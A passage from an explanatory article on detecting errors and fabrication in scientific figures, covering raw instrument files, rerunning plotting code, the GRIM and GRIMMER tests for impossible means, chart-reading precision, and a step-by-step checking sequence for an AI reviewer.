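The file from the instrument may contain still more information. Many instruments record 65,536 levels of grey, while an ordinary greyscale JPEG has at most 256. If an author simply converts a JPEG into the instrument's format, the new file still has at most 256 greys, which a program can count. Further processing could add the missing greys, so a normal count doesn't prove that the file is original.

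Some manufacturers also offer a digital fingerprint for the raw image. In a video from Technology Networks, a Cytiva specialist explains how it can confirm that a gel or blot image is unaltered. Without one, even cropping an image or saving it again can remove the details of how and when the instrument took it. STM, the publishers' association, considers raw microscope images with these details essential, but notes that investigations often find some missing.

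### Rerunning the plotting code

For a chart, the equivalent of an uncropped blot is the data file and the code that draws the chart. Suppose the drug trial's researchers deposit a file with one row for each of 200 patients, 100 on each drug. If the chart's bars stand at 50% and 54%, a program that counts the recoveries in each group should find 50 and 54. If it finds 50 and 51, the chart or the file is wrong.

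This check can reveal hospitals that the chart leaves out and the group sizes needed to calculate the uncertainty, which redrawing the chart from extracted values can't do. It also doesn't depend on how well a model reads the picture.

The code also needs inspection, because it might have the numbers 50 and 54 typed in by hand and draw the same chart whatever the data file contains. The reviewer can test this by changing a few rows in a copy of the file and running the code again. If the bars don't change, the code isn't using those rows. If the code drops any patients before counting, the paper should explain this.

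An AI reviewer should compare the plotted values rather than the images, because a new font or software version can change thousands of pixels without changing a number. It should also run the code in an isolated environment, since the authors could have included harmful commands.

### Impossible averages

Even when authors don't share their data, readers can sometimes find an error from the printed numbers alone. Suppose 25 people rate a treatment from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and a chart gives their mean rating as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 25 is 86.75. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so the mean can't be 3.47.

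Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this into a general check. If N people each answer L questions and the authors report the average to D decimal places, the reported mean m is possible only if some whole number k satisfies

m = k / (N × L), rounded to D decimal places

The test can rule out some values only when the number of people multiplied by the number of questions is less than 10 to the power D, where D is the number of decimal places reported. With two decimal places, that usually means fewer than 100 people answering one question.

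A mistyped mean can still pass by chance. With 25 people, a mean can have only 25 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99, so about a quarter of random typing errors would produce a possible mean. With 75 people, three-quarters would. But if a paper with 75 people had six mistyped means, all six would have only a 17.8% chance of passing together.

The test also works on percentages. If 30 patients took the new drug, 16 recoveries would be 53% and 17 would be 57%, so a bar labelled 54% must be wrong.

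Standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings vary, can be impossible too. scrutiny's *GRIMMER*, the documentation for a program that runs such checks, describes an extension of the test to them. If the 25 ratings add up to 87, their squares must also add up to a whole number. If the squares add up to 337, the standard deviation is 1.19, and if they add up to 338, it is 1.21. No whole number lies between those totals, so a reported 1.20 is impossible.

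Brown and Heathers tried their test on 260 psychology papers. Only 71 contained numbers the test could check, but 36 of those had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. The researchers asked for the data behind 21 papers and received them for nine. All nine had at least one real reporting error, and two needed extensive corrections. The other 12 could have more or fewer errors, because authors who share data may differ from those who don't.

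An impossible mean shows that the report contains an error, but not where the error is. Some of the 25 people may have skipped the question. If only 19 answered and their ratings added up to 66, the mean would be 3.47, and the error would be in the stated sample size.

### How precisely a chart must be read

These calculations use printed numbers. If the chart has only a bar and an axis, the reader has to estimate the mean from the bar's height. An impossible value can be at most half a step from the nearest possible one, so the reading error must be smaller than that. The table applies this to a chart whose axis runs from 1 to 7 and is as tall as the drug chart's, about 1,330 pixels in the image a current Claude model receives.

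| People answering | Step between possible means | Reading error must be below | Height of that error in the image the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 22 px |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 11 px |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4.4 px |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.2 px |

These are the most generous limits. Even with 25 people, a bar drawn at 3.47 is only 0.01 from the possible value of 3.48, so a reader would need to be accurate to within about 2 pixels to tell the two apart. Each of the model's tokens spans about 0.13 points on this axis.

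The usual 5% tolerance in chart question answering is far too loose for this purpose. If the correct value is 3.48, it accepts any answer from about 3.31 to 3.65, a range that contains nine possible means. A model that scores well on such a test could therefore accuse honest researchers of publishing an impossible number. It should apply the arithmetic only to printed numbers, or measure an enlarged image with a separate program whose error is known.

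Comparing a chart with the paper's text and tables requires less precision. If the bar for the new drug's recovery rate stands at about 54% and a table gives 45%, a reading error of one point doesn't matter, though it would make the comparison useless if the table gave 53.5%. A model can also be off by much more than usual on a chart that is hard to read, so it should read the bar again from an enlarged crop before reporting a conflict. There may also be a good explanation for the difference, such as a table that includes every patient who entered the trial and a chart that shows only those who finished it.

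### When the raw data are invented

All of these checks assume that the data came from a real experiment. In *How AI will end science fraud*, a post on the research-integrity blog For Better Science, Schneider (2026) warns that AI tools can now generate convincing research data, even raw data, from nothing. Schneider also notes that AI can be trained to find tiny duplications in measurements, and leaves open whether fabrication or detection will win.

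A forger could easily invent the drug trial by creating a file of 200 patients in which 50 recovered on the old drug and 54 on the new one. The plotting code would draw the right bars, the percentages would be possible and the tables would agree with the chart. These checks are good at finding mistakes and careless changes, which usually affect one part of a paper and not another. But if a forger computes everything else from invented raw data, the parts will agree.

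Better evidence comes from records that the authors don't control. A hospital can confirm how many patients it treated, and a public registry may show how many the researchers planned to recruit. In a laboratory experiment, the instrument could digitally sign each file when recording it, so a forger would need the instrument's private key or a staged sample. Repeating the experiment is the most direct test, but it is often too slow or expensive for peer review.

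### A checking sequence for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer could run the cheaper checks first and ask for more material only when it needs it:

1. **Keep the original file.** Run a C2PA or DICOM validator and any available watermark detector on it before resizing or converting the image. For C2PA records, use a second validator if the result matters, because validators can disagree.
2. **Check the printed numbers.** Test whether the means, percentages and standard deviations are possible for the stated sample sizes.
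3. **Compare the figure with the text and tables.** Report a conflict only when it is clearly larger than the likely reading error.
4. **Request the source.** For a blot or photograph, this means the uncropped image and the instrument's file. For a chart, it means the data and the plotting code.
5. **Recompute the figure.** Run the code on the data, test whether the plot responds to changes in them, and look for missing groups or patients.
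6. **Report each conflict with its calculation.** A human editor can then check the arithmetic and ask the authors about it without accusing them of fraud.

The reviewer should report a separate result for each step instead of one score for authenticity. A valid signature and an impossible mean are evidence about different things, so neither cancels out the other.

An AI reviewer should refuse to judge whether a figure matches its data when the authors have supplied no data and the printed numbers don't settle the question, or when a suspected conflict is smaller than the error in reading values off the figure. If the only evidence against a photograph is that it looks artificial, the reviewer should ask for the original file and give no verdict, because detectors and people are often wrong about such images. A missing signature is no reason to suspect an old file.

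Even when every check succeeds, the reviewer should not say whether the experiment took place. For the drug chart, it could report that the data lists 54 of the 100 patients on the new drug as recovered, which matches the chart. It could add that an editor would have to ask the hospitals whether those patients exist.
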